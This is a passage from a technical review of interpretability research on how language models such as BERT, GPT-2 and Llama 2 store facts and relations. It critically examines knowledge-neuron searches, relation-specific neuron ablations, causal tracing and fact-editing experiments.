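| Change in the answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on texts with the subject and the answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on texts with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Average activation on random prompts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

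The probability changes are relative, so a drop of 29 per cent takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. For the first two kinds of text in the table, Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web and blanked out the answer, or a random word if the sentence didn't contain the answer.

The last three rows show why the activation ranking did so badly. Its neurons fire almost as strongly on random prompts as on sentences about the fact. They resemble neuron 2 in the five-neuron model, which had the highest activation on every relation's prompts but contributed little to the answer. Subtracting each neuron's average activation on other relations would probably have removed most of them, but Dai and colleagues didn't try this. Their comparison is therefore good evidence against ranking by raw activation, but provides little evidence about ranking by activation differences.

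An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, repeated the suppression and amplification tests on a version of BERT that ignores capital letters. The results were similar, although suppression affected supposedly unrelated facts slightly more. The developer suspects that some of the "unrelated" prompts expressed the same fact in different words.

### Sharing within a relation

Dai and colleagues treat the smaller overlap between facts as an advantage of their method, because the neurons it finds are more exclusive to each fact. That makes sense if the goal is to edit one fact without disturbing others. In their editing experiment, they discarded any neuron that belonged to 10 per cent or more of the relation's facts. They then subtracted the old answer's vector from each remaining neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction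 in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

A search for relation neurons should look for the discarded neurons, because facts with the same relation share them. A neuron for "capital of", for example, should appear for Ireland, France and Kuwait. Only sharing across different relations is evidence against a candidate.

The activation ranking looks less bad when judged by how many more neurons are shared within a relation than across relations. Two facts of the same relation share 2.85 of its neurons, and two facts of different relations share 1.92, a difference of 0.93. For integrated gradients, the difference is 1.14. This is a rough measure, but it suggests that in both rankings, two facts of the same relation share about one neuron connected with that relation. That neuron is harder to pick out in the activation ranking, which also includes neurons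 that fire on everything.

That one neuron still might not be a relation neuron. Facts of the same relation share templates and a type of answer, and often the answer itself. "Asia" is the correct continent for Kuwait and dozens of other countries, and a neuron that promotes "Asia" would appear on all their lists. An average over pairs also can't distinguish one neuron shared across the whole relation from several neurons that are each shared by a group of facts.

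Some examples from the web texts suggest that the neurons respond to the relation. The neurons for (Ireland, capital, Dublin) had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination in Ireland. Both sentences contain the subject and the answer, but the first also contains the word "capital", which could explain the difference. Dai and colleagues also show only the highest and lowest sentences for three facts.

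They came closest to testing for relation neurons when they tried to erase whole relations. For each of four relations, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so a higher value means a worse prediction.

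| Relation erased | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Increase for other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | 1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | 4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | 10.1% |

Erasing a relation's 20 neurons raised perplexity by 37 to 141 per cent on that relation and much less on others. But BERT was already close to guessing on birthplaces and occupations, where its perplexity was above 1,000 before the erasure. Dai and colleagues also chose the neurons using all the facts of the relation. A set of 20 could therefore include neurons for the most common answers, such as large cities or popular occupations, and damage the relation without containing any neurons for the relation itself. Testing this would require held-out entities whose answers were not used to choose the neurons.

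### The same method finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar instead of facts, using the rule that makes "those horses" correct and "that horses" incorrect. They took 1,000 sentences with this kind of agreement from BLiMP, a collection of paired correct and incorrect sentences, and searched BERT for the neurons behind "this", "that", "these" and "those". They paired each of these words with each noun and inserted every pair into all 1,000 sentences, which took the place of the paraphrases.

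The search found two main neurons. One appeared for every combination with "these" or "those". The other appeared for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of those with "that". Neither appeared for combinations of the opposite grammatical number.

Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which had not been used to find the neuron, and raised the probability of most singular words. This is a stronger test of generality than Dai and colleagues ran on relations, and the effect mostly generalized. But the probability of "scattered" also fell, although the word is grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". It more often comes before a plural, and Niu and colleagues argue that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, which only partly matches the grammatical category.

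They also found that facts were no more localised than grammar. They measured how similar the pattern of neuron scores was across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Six sets of grammatical agreement sentences scored between 0.55 and 0.67, and six of the relations from ParaRel scored between 0.26 and 0.68. The neurons identified for grammar and for facts were both mostly in the top layers.

Niu and colleagues also object that the edits rarely change what the model predicts. After they suppressed the neurons, BERT still preferred the correct word in 94.8 per cent of cases, down from 100 per cent, and the drop was smaller on three other sets of sentences. Probabilities can still change a lot without changing the prediction. If "those" has a probability of 0.1 and "that" has 0.001, halving the first and quadrupling the second still leaves "those" far more likely. For facts, they cite tests by Yao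 and colleagues on two larger models, where editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66 to 47.86 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that these don't amount to knowledge.

The failure to overturn predictions is a good argument against the idea that a handful of neurons contain a fact. It is a weaker argument against relation neurons, because a neuron can contribute to every answer about chief executives without determining any of them by itself. The "scattered" example is a stronger objection to them, because a neuron that helps with company_ceo could be responding to the vocabulary of business news, and a search that uses only prompts about chief executives wouldn't reveal this.

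### Neurons for a fact or for a question

*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) defends a weaker version of the original idea, in which knowledge neurons are tied to a particular wording of a question. On this view, a fact has no fixed set of neurons, and attention selects the neurons that suit the wording.

They used ParaRel prompts with GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and searched for neurons separately on each paraphrase. Their consistency score is the number of neurons that appear for at least two paraphrases of a fact, divided by the number that appear for any. This score should be high if the assumption behind the paraphrase filter is sound. Using the method of Dai and colleagues and a fixed cut-off, they classed 44 per cent of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 60 per cent in Llama 2 and 84 per cent in Llama 3. For 77 per cent of facts in Llama 3, three different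 search methods all gave this result. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but even the facts that passed it in Llama 3 had an average consistency of only 0.16.

Erasing the neurons gave similar results. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, erasing the neurons for one wording had an effect score of 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for every wording of an inconsistent fact worked better across wordings, but increased perplexity on ordinary text by 105 per cent.

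Chen and colleagues present this as a refinement of the theory, but it seriously weakens Dai and colleagues' assumption that the neurons which express a fact are the ones its paraphrases share. If most facts have few such neurons, the filter discards most of what the model uses for a given question. A relation neuron also has to keep its role when the wording changes, or else it is specific to a template. A small group of relation neurons could still be shared across wordings, but the results make it risky to search for them with only one template per relation.

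### Many neurons influence an answer

The knowledge neuron method keeps only the top-ranked neurons, so it does not show how much the others matter. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured this in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, using seven models, including Llama 2 7B and two sizes of BERT. They took factual prompts that a model answered correctly, shifted the activation of one randomly chosen neuron in small steps from −10 to 10, and recorded the probability of the correct answer at each step.

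Within a range of ±2, the probability changed almost linearly for at least 92 per cent of the sampled neurons in six of the models, and for 65 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The slope is the neuron's measured gradient. About half the slopes were positive and half negative. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the slopes of all the neurons and added up their absolute values, starting with the largest. The total kept rising until the last neurons were included. They conclude that most neurons influence the answer.

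*Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models*, the first report of this work, goes further and argues that no "decisive" knowledge neurons exist. It reports a total gradient size of 129.70 for BERT-base and 0.36 for Llama 2 7B. BERT has 36,864 neurons, so raising an average neuron's activation by 1 changes the answer's probability by about a third of a percentage point. In Llama 2, the probability would change by one or two millionths.

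These results are compatible with those of Dai and colleagues, because four neurons with unusually large effects can reduce a probability by 29 per cent while thousands of others have small effects that add up. A steep gradient also doesn't mean that a neuron contributes to the answer. In the five-neuron model, neuron 3 had the steepest gradient but contributed nothing because it never fired. Zhao and colleagues therefore show that many neurons could affect an answer if someone changed them, which is a weaker claim than that the model relies on all of them. They also don't test whether the influence is specific to a fact or relation.

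The signs of the slopes that Zhao and colleagues measured are also odd. For a smooth function and a small shift, the measured slope should equal the gradient from the usual backward pass, but in the two BERT models the correlations between them were −0.89 and −0.93. The sizes matched well, and they corrected the signs by multiplying the computed gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation. One possible explanation is that their shifts pushed activations away from zero, so that a "positive" shift made a negative activation more negative. This wouldn't affect the argument that many neurons have influence, which depends on the sizes, but it makes the labels "positive" and "negative" hard to interpret.

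Integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.74 with the measured slopes in BERT-base and 0.54 in Llama 2 7B. The two shouldn't match exactly, because integrated gradients multiply the slope by the activation. Dai and colleagues keep only the highest positive scores, so they miss neurons that lower the correct answer's probability. Zhao and colleagues tried to raise that probability in Llama 2 7B by shifting 1, 4 or 16 top neurons. Choosing from both the neurons that raise it and those that lower it worked better than choosing by integrated gradients.

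### Gradient attribution in Llama 2

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) adapted the knowledge neuron method to Llama 2 7B and called the result QRNCA. They turned each question into a multiple-choice question, so the output is the probability of a single letter even when the answer is a long sentence. They used several prompt templates and shuffled the options to reduce the risk of finding neurons for an option letter, such as "B", instead of the answer itself.

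In Llama's gated units, the activation is the product of an input value u and a gate value, so either value could be scaled. QRNCA takes the gradient with respect to u because this found better neurons than the gate did in preliminary tests. According to the method's equations, the choice shouldn't matter, because scaling either value from zero to its actual value while the other stays fixed has the same effect on the product. The reported difference may therefore come from the code, which might, for example, have used the gate value from before the Swish function was applied.

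The method's main addition is a penalty for neurons that turn up everywhere. It multiplies each neuron's attribution score by

log(number of questions ÷ (number of questions whose list includes the neuron + 1))

It then removes "common neurons", which appear on more than a set percentage of the lists. Many of these promote option letters or words such as "and" and "the".

The tests used 552 questions from six school subjects and 600 questions in six languages. The score in the table is the average change in the correct answer's probability on related questions, divided by the change on unrelated ones. A score of 1 means the neurons have no selective effect.

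| Ranking | Subjects, neurons boosted | Subjects, neurons suppressed | Languages, neurons boosted | Languages, neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRNCA | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |
| QRNCA with common neurons left in | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| QRNCA without the penalty | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Knowledge neurons, multiple-choice version | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

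On school subjects, the original gradient method did no better than activation. Most of QRNCA's advantage came from discarding neurons that many questions share. The activation ranking wasn't filtered this way, so the table doesn't separate the contributions of gradients and filtering to the final gap. The score is a ratio, so a value of 36 can reflect a very small effect on unrelated questions as well as a large effect on related ones.

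The penalty can lower the weight of the very neurons that a relation search is trying to find. Suppose a neuron appears on the lists of all 100 biology questions and no others. With natural logarithms and all 552 questions in the count, its weight is log(552/101), or about 1.7. A neuron that appears for just one question gets log(552/2), or about 5.6. The neuron that best represents biology therefore receives less than a third of the weight of a neuron tied to a single question. A relation neuron would lose weight in the same way, and if every question in the set were about the same relation, the method would remove it as a common neuron. To avoid this, the penalty would have to count relations rather than questions, so that a neuron could appear for every company without losing weight.

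## Activations: relation-specific neurons in Llama 2

Dai and colleagues' activation ranking did badly in BERT because it favoured neurons that fire on almost any text. Liu and colleagues also used activations, but they compared each neuron's activity on one relation with its activity on others. They then switched off the 3,000 highest-ranked neurons together in Llama 2 and tested the model on facts they hadn't used in the search. They concluded that relation-specific neurons exist. They posted the work in February 2025 and published it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing.

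### Facts and prompts

The facts come from the dataset from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), a paper that tested whether a linear function of the subject's representation could predict a model's answer. Liu and colleagues kept the 12 relations with more than 300 facts each. Six are about people (father, mother, occupation, instrument, sport and playing position), two are about companies and two are about landmarks. The other two link products to companies and stars to constellations.

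For each relation, they set aside 50 random facts for testing and turned the rest into prompts. They had the model generate two tokens per prompt and kept only the prompts where these matched the first two tokens of the correct answer. They reasoned that if the model uses relation neurons to produce an answer, those neurons should be active when it gets the answer right.

The prompts that passed are the positive examples. For each one, they drew four prompts at random from the other relations as negative examples. Drawing different negatives hardly changed which neurons they found.

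### Average precision

A neuron here is one output of a gate, up or down matrix. Liu and colleagues average its values over all the tokens of a prompt to get one number per prompt. They use this number to predict whether the prompt is about the relation, with a higher value meaning that it is more likely to be, and measure how good the predictions are with *average precision*. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* (2021) had proposed ranking neurons in this way to find "expert units", the neurons that respond to a concept.

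The score, average precision (AP), is computed from a list of all the prompts sorted by the neuron's value, from highest to lowest. At each positive example, precision is the share of prompts so far that are positive. AP is the mean of these precisions. Prompts with equal values count as a single step.

Here is an invented case with two prompts about chief executives and eight about other things.

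| Neuron | Values on the CEO prompts | Values on the other eight | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.7 once, 0.1 seven times | 0.83 |
| B | 5 and 5 | always 5 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.002 and 0.002 | always 0.001 | 1.00 |
| D | −2 and −3 | always 0 | 0.16 |

For neuron A, the sorted list begins with a CEO prompt, then a non-CEO prompt, then the second CEO prompt. The precision is 1/1 at the first CEO prompt and 2/3 at the second, for a mean of 0.83.

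Neuron B, the kind of neuron that filled Dai and colleagues' activation ranking, has an AP of only 0.20, the share of CEO prompts in the sample. In the five-neuron model, AP would rank the redundant neurons 4 and 5 first, as the activation difference did.

Neuron C gets a perfect score even though its values hardly change, because AP depends only on their order. Such a small change may not affect the model's answer. Neuron D separates the two groups perfectly but scores below chance, because its values are lower on the CEO prompts. The sign of an up output is arbitrary, so the search can miss up outputs that separate the groups in this direction.

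### What a high score can reflect

A neuron can get a high AP without representing the relation. Suppose a neuron's value is 1 when the subject is a company and 0 otherwise, and the negative examples come evenly from the other 11 relations. With 110 CEO prompts there are 440 negatives, 40 of them from company_hq, the only other relation with companies as subjects. The neuron's value is 1 for all 110 positives and for those 40 negatives, so its AP is 110/150, or 0.73. It gets the same score for company_hq, so a general company neuron could rank high for both relations.

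A neuron for people would score much lower, because five other relations also have people as subjects. For person_mother, it would respond to 110 positives and 200 negatives, giving an AP of 0.35. This may help explain what Liu and colleagues found when they searched for concept neurons in the 13B model. There were clear overlaps between company_ceo and "company", and between landmark_continent and "landmark", but little between person_mother and "person". They suggest that "person" is too general a concept. The choice of relations may also matter, since half of them are about people and a person neuron does little to distinguish one of these from another.

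The wording of the prompts may also produce high scores. Eight of the 12 relations have only one English template. A neuron that responds to the word "constellation" can separate star_constellation perfectly, and the test prompts contain the same word. This is a serious concern because *Knowledge Localization*, by Chen and colleagues, found that many knowledge neurons changed when the question was reworded.

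Averaging over tokens can also make a neuron's score depend on prompt length. For example, a neuron might have a value of 10 on the marker that opens every prompt and zero on all later tokens. Its average would be 1 on a 10-token prompt and 0.5 on a 20-token prompt. The neuron would tend to score well for relations with short prompts, although it carries no information about what those relations mean.

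Because of these problems, AP alone can't identify relation neurons, though the top 3,000 may still include some. The case for them therefore depends on what happens when those 3,000 are turned off.

### Switching off 3,000 neurons

The top 3,000 neurons are 0.36 per cent of the 835,584 in the 7B model. Liu and colleagues set these 3,000 to zero while the model answered and compared the result with the average from zeroing 10 random sets of 3,000 neurons. *Self-conditioning pre-trained language models* instead set its expert units to the values they typically have when a concept is present, so that the model would write about that concept.

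Switching off the selected neurons caused a clear drop in accuracy on the prompts used in the search and, for most relations, a notable drop on the held-out facts, while switching off random neurons made little difference. In the 13B model, accuracy on landmark_country fell to zero, but both models still gave some correct answers for every other relation. When Liu and colleagues selected neurons from the attention matrices instead, switching them off had inconsistent effects on the targeted relations.

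Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers, whereas Niu and colleagues' gradient search in BERT had mostly found neurons in the top layers. The two studies used different scores as well as different models. A neuron near the output can have a large gradient because it directly promotes the answer, while AP is high for neurons that respond selectively to the question, which could happen in much earlier layers.

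Liu and colleagues argue that the drop on held-out facts must be due to the relation, because the search prompts and test prompts share no entities. Their design does ensure that the test subjects are new, but the answers can still repeat. Many landmarks in both sets will be in Europe, so neurons that promote "Europe" could cause the drop, just as neurons for "Asia" could explain some of the sharing in BERT.

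The relation company_ceo is a better test because companies rarely share a chief executive. The model still answered 11 held-out company_ceo prompts correctly with the top 1,000 neurons turned off, but got them wrong with the top 3,000 off. The same happened with six prompts for person_father and seven for person_mother. Neurons for particular answers are unlikely to explain these failures, but neurons that respond to the template or help produce any person's name might.

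Random neurons are also a weak baseline, because they come from all layers and many may be nearly inactive on the prompts. Neurons that the same search selected for other relations make a fairer comparison and provide better evidence of specificity. Liu and colleagues ran this test as well. As they switched off more of a relation's neurons, accuracy on that relation fell, while average accuracy on the other 11 relations stayed fairly stable until 3,000 to 10,000 neurons were off.

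Even so, the selected neurons may not be the only ones that could have been chosen. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) examined a similar claim about neurons that predict when a model will give false answers. Suppressing the selected set changed accuracy more than suppressing random neurons, but the selection method had picked representatives from clusters of correlated neurons, and others could have served as well. The selected neurons also varied with the topic, and none appeared for all three sets of questions. Liu and colleagues' sets are larger and their selection method is different, but their ablation test would give a similar positive result if many other neurons carried the same information.

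### How many neurons a relation needs

Liu and colleagues chose 3,000 neurons as a compromise between covering a relation and keeping the set small. They varied the number from 10 to 50,000 and found large differences between relations. Switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy on star_constellation from 80 to 50 per cent and had a similar effect on person_plays_instrument. For person_occupation, accuracy was still about 20 per cent with 50,000 neurons off.

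They suggest that a relation with few possible answers depends on fewer neurons. If so, some of the 50 neurons for star_constellation may promote particular constellations, which would bring back the problem of shared answers. The number of answers can't explain all the differences between relations, though. The most resistant relations in both models were person_occupation and product_company, two of the four relations with more than one English template. Perhaps varied wording makes it harder to find neurons that work for every prompt. The other two, company_ceo and person_sport_position, didn't stand out as resistant, so this is only a suggestion.

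In the original version, Liu and colleagues use the term *neuron cumulativity* for a trend in accuracy, in which switching off more of a relation's neurons damages more of its facts. In the revised abstract, they instead describe cumulativity as many neurons contributing jointly to a relation's facts, with none encoding a fact completely by itself.

Liu and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on that claim. They took the held-out prompts that the model answered correctly with the top 1,000 neurons off but incorrectly with the top 3,000 off, then switched off only the additional 2,000. If those 2,000 neurons were enough to cause the failures, the model should have failed on the same prompts again. It failed on only 25 of the 103 prompts across all 12 relations.

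| Relation | Prompts that failed between 1,000 and 3,000 | Failed with only the additional 2,000 off |
|---|---|---|
| company_ceo | 11 | 2 |
| star_constellation | 14 | 0 |
| person_pro_sport | 8 | 0 |
| person_sport_position | 20 | 11 |
| person_mother | 7 | 5 |
| All 12 relations | 103 | 25 |

Most failures therefore required both groups of neurons to be off. The groups may be redundant, like neurons 4 and 5 in the five-neuron model, or their effects may simply add up. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 3 points above the next-best answer's, and switching off either group reduces this lead by 2. The answer then changes only when both groups are off.

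Accuracy can't distinguish these possibilities because it only measures whether the answer changed, but logits could. Switching off both groups should reduce the lead by 4 points, the sum of the separate losses, if the effects add up, and by more if the groups are redundant. An experimenter could estimate the effect of a set from single-neuron ablations only if the effects add up.

Specificity also has limits when 50,000 neurons, about 6 per cent of the total, are turned off. For most relations, turning off the relation's neurons seldom brought accuracy on other relations close to zero, but turning off the company_hq neurons did so for every relation. Liu and colleagues suspect that some of the company_hq neurons are needed for generating text in general.

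### Shared neurons

Two lists of 3,000 neurons drawn at random from all 835,584 would share about 11. The lists for person_occupation and person_sport_position share 297, and those for person_father and person_mother share 2,053, more than two-thirds of each list.

These overlaps are too large to be explained by the lists all being concentrated in the middle layers. Each layer has 26,112 neurons, and two random lists would share 297 only if they were drawn from a pool slightly larger than one layer. To share 2,053, they would have to be drawn from a pool of about 4,400 neurons.

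A neuron on both parent lists must respond to something the two relations share, which could be parenthood, the phrase "is named" in both templates, or the celebrities who are subjects in both sets of facts. Fewer than a third of the neurons on the person_father list could therefore represent "father" as distinct from "mother".

Liu and colleagues call this sharing *neuron versatility*, and also use the term when switching off one relation's neurons damages another relation. Switching off the neurons for person_father reduced accuracy on person_mother, as their overlap would suggest. In the 13B model, several relations involving location shared many neurons, and switching off those for landmark_country damaged a number of these relations. The 7B model showed less sharing and less damage.

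Overlap can't reliably predict that damage, though, because it is the same in both directions, while the damage can be much greater in one. In both models, switching off the neurons for person_pro_sport greatly reduced accuracy on person_sport_position, but the reverse had no such effect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model has to identify the sport before it can determine the position. Midfielder, for example, is a position in football but not in basketball.

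The two measures can also differ for other reasons. AP measures how well a relation can be read from a neuron, so two relations can share neurons that the model uses for neither. The damage can also come from neurons outside the overlap, which make up 2,703 of the 3,000 on each list for occupation and playing position. And a shared neuron can help one relation while hurting the other. For example, a neuron that promotes chief executives' names whenever a company appears would help on company_ceo but could make the right city less likely on company_hq.

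The neurons for company_ceo and company_hq overlap extensively, yet switching off the company_ceo neurons slightly improved accuracy on company_hq in both models. Liu and colleagues call this *neuron interference*. In the 7B model, accuracy on person_mother improved when they switched off the neurons for any of five other relations, most of which are not closely related to it.

These gains need more support than the losses on the targeted relations. With 132 pairs of different relations in each model and only 50 test facts per relation, small gains could easily appear in some pairs by chance. If the model originally answers 20 of the 50 correctly, one more correct answer counts as a 5 per cent improvement. The result for company_hq is more interesting because it appeared in both models, but the experiment would need to be repeated with several sets of test facts to show whether it is real.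 Other effects differed between the models. For example, switching off neurons for landmark_country helped landmark_continent in the 7B model and hurt it in the 13B model.

### Other languages and frequent facts

Translating the test prompts is a partial check on the problem of wording. Liu and colleagues translated them into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese but used the neurons they had found with English prompts. Accuracy was already lower in these languages, especially in Chinese and Japanese. Switching off the neurons reduced accuracy for most relations in nearly all the languages.

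A neuron that responded only to the English words of a template shouldn't have this effect. The check is weaker for prompts that keep an English term. The German and Japanese versions of company_ceo still contain "CEO", while the Spanish and French ones use a title or abbreviation in their own language. The answers also stay the same in translation, so neurons for a particular country or continent could still explain part of the drop. Liu and colleagues point to earlier evidence that Llama 2 processes other languages through a shared, largely English representation in its middle layers, where most of the selected neurons are. But some neurons seem to depend on the language. In the 13B model, switching off the landmark_country neurons removed all correct answers in English but not in German.

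After losing 3,000 neurons, Llama 2 can still recall some of the facts in a relation but not others. Liu and colleagues suspected that facts which appear more often in the training data would be more robust. Llama 2's training data isn't public, so they searched Dolma, an open collection of 3 trillion tokens, and counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer. For each relation, they then compared the average counts for the facts the model still recalled and the facts it lost.

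The surviving facts were more common in 9 of 12 relations in the 7B model and 9 of 11 in the 13B model. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired values without assuming they follow a bell curve, gave p = 0.11 for the 7B model and p = 0.03 for the 13B model. The first result isn't significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and the second would miss the stricter 2.5 per cent threshold often used for two tests. The direction is plausible and consistent, but the evidence is weak.

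Even a reliable link wouldn't show that frequent facts use more neurons, because the model might just be more confident about them. An answer that leads by 6 logits can stay ahead after a drop that would reverse a lead of 2, even if both facts use the same neurons in the same way.

### The choice of signal and relation

Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) reconsidered the method in *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. Hirlimann and two co-authors had also worked on the original study. The team reports that the conclusions depend heavily on choices in the search, including how many neurons to select and which internal signal to measure.

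They find that the number of relevant neurons varies from one relation to another. The original experiments had already suggested this, since disabling 50 neurons was enough to seriously damage star_constellation, but disabling 50,000 did not eliminate person_occupation. A fixed list of 3,000 may therefore include many irrelevant neurons for one relation and miss important ones for another. It also makes overlaps hard to compare, because two relations could share most of the neurons that matter to them while the rest of their lists differ.

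There may be no single right number, since models don't seem to process all relations alike. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, a linear function of the subject's representation reproduced the model's predictions more than 60 per cent of the time for almost half the relations. It did poorly on the company CEO relation, which suggests the model uses a more complicated computation for that relation.

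Hirlimann and colleagues also find that the choice of internal signal affects the results. To see why this can happen, suppose a gated hidden unit in Llama 2 has an up value of 3 on CEO prompts and 0 elsewhere, and a gate value that is always −4. Its up output has a perfect AP, but the gate is nearly closed, so the unit passes on a product of only about −0.2, and switching it off changes almost nothing. A high gate value is a better sign that a unit is active than a high up value. This could be why gate outputs alone worked better than up outputs alone for Liu and colleagues, whose search didn't include the product.

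Liu and colleagues had suggested that person_father and person_mother share so many neurons because their facts share so many subjects. Hirlimann and colleagues conclude that the entanglement between relations is structural and that shared subjects don't explain it. This fits the original study's finding that company_ceo and company_hq also shared neurons, though they had almost no subjects in common. These results don't settle what the relations do share, which could be a type of subject, a type of answer or a step in the computation.

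In the original study, switching off the 3,000 neurons selected for product_company had only a moderate effect. Hirlimann and colleagues argue that the search found no strong set of neurons because product_company combines several different things, not because it has no relation neurons. When they narrowed the relation to car_company, switching off the selected neurons had a substantially stronger effect. They describe this part of the work as preliminary.

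The original prompts contain a small sign of the same problem. The German, Spanish and Japanese versions of product_company ask for the "company/country" that developed the product, presumably because some of the correct answers are countries. A model need not recall the maker of a car and the maker of a piece of software in the same way, even if a dataset puts both under one heading.

A search may fail because the benchmark's category doesn't match anything the model treats as a single relation, in which case the failure is weak evidence about relation neurons in general. However, car_company is also narrower in that all its subjects are cars and its answers come from a fairly small group of manufacturers. The switch to car_company would therefore also make neurons for cars, or for names such as "Chrysler", look more important. A test could switch off the same neurons and ask other questions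 about cars, such as when a car was launched. If those answers also got worse, the neurons would be more likely to represent cars than the relation between a car and its maker.

A researcher who keeps splitting a relation until the ablation works will probably find something, because the smallest possible category is a single fact and Dai and colleagues' method already finds neurons for single facts. To avoid this, researchers could choose the narrower relation before seeing any ablation results and compare it with random groups of the same number of products. If car_company still gave a much stronger effect than the random groups, it would be harder to attribute the result to the choice of category.

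## Interventions: tracing relations through layers, heads and neurons

The BERT and Llama 2 studies looked for relations in single neurons, then tested those neurons by switching them off. This approach could be misleading because relations may depend on attention heads as much as on MLP neurons, and later parts of a model may compensate for an ablation and hide its effect. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly by intervening on larger components such as whole layers and attention heads.

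### Causal tracing

Ablation damages one component of a working model. Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, repairs one component of a damaged model and measures how much of the answer comes back. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The CEO of NVIDIA is", and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of some of the words, so the model usually loses the answer.
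3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one recorded activation, at one token and one layer. The model recomputes everything that follows.

The score is the *indirect effect*:

indirect effect = P(answer, restored run) − P(answer, corrupted run)

Suppose the probability of "Jensen" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The indirect effect of the restored activation is then 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30.

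The words that receive noise determine what the method traces. Adding noise to "NVIDIA" destroys information about the company, and tracing this way pointed to MLP layers in the lower half of the model, at the last token of the subject. Tracing the relation requires adding noise to the other words in the prompt.

Some high scores are built into the method. The prediction depends only on the last token's vector after the final layer, so restoring that vector always brings back the clean answer. Restoring a corrupted word's vector at the first layer just removes the noise from that word. The informative scores come from restoring vectors between these two points.

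### Corrupting the relation words

In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) corrupted the relation words of 1,207 factual statements in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). They found high indirect effects in the last layers at the final token and in the early layers at the corrupted words, the two places where the method tends to produce high scores. They also found a strong effect in the middle attention layers at the last corrupted token.

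To separate the effects of MLP and attention, they repeated the restored run with either the MLP blocks or the attention layers frozen at their corrupted values. If freezing a component removes the benefit of restoring an activation, that benefit must have passed through the component. They concluded that the relation depends on the higher MLP layers and the middle-to-upper attention layers, and that attention modules encode a significant part of relational knowledge.

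"Encode" may be too strong. "CEO" can reach the prediction only through attention, so tracing the relation should find attention layers even if they only move information that other components use. The result still shows that a search limited to MLP neurons misses part of the path.

Wei and colleagues also edited facts through the subject and through the relation. They reasoned that if the two are equal parts of one stored fact, both edits should have the same result. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the model produced the new answer. ROME rewrites the weights of one MLP layer, and MEMIT spreads the change over several.

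| Edit | Model | Tested through the entity | Tested through the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation, with ROME | GPT-2 XL | 27.9 | 100.0 |
| Relation, with MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 24.2 | 91.4 |
| Relation, with ROME | GPT-J | 31.0 | 100.0 |
| Relation, with MEMIT | GPT-J | 18.9 | 100.0 |
| Entity, with ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.9 | 96.1 |
| Entity, with MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| Entity, with ROME | GPT-J | 100.0 | 91.4 |
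| Entity, with MEMIT | GPT-J | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Edits through the entity mostly carried over to the relation tests, but edits through the relation rarely carried over to the entity tests. Wei and colleagues infer that models store entities and relations separately. However, the same gap appeared with MEND, which trains extra networks to compute the weight changes and doesn't locate the fact first. In GPT-2 XL, MEND scored 100 per cent on the relation tests and 22.3 per cent on the entity tests. Because the gap appears regardless of how the editor chooses the weights, it is weak evidence about where the model stores either one, and it may come from a difference between the two sets of test questions.

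### Edits that spill over

The position of an edit gives clearer evidence. ROME edits at the last token of the subject, which is "Messi" in "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of". Because the model reads from left to right, it hasn't yet reached the words that specify the relation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied relation-specific neurons) argue in the 2025 conference paper *Relation Also Knows* that such an edit can't be limited to one relation. After they used ROME to change Messi's native language to Chinese, GPT-2 XL also named Shanghai Shenhua as his club instead of FC Barcelona.

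The first experiment traced the relation across 1,000 facts by restoring one MLP output at a time. The table shows the indirect effect in percentage points, averaged over layers.

| Restored position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Last token of the subject | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token after the subject | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
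| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

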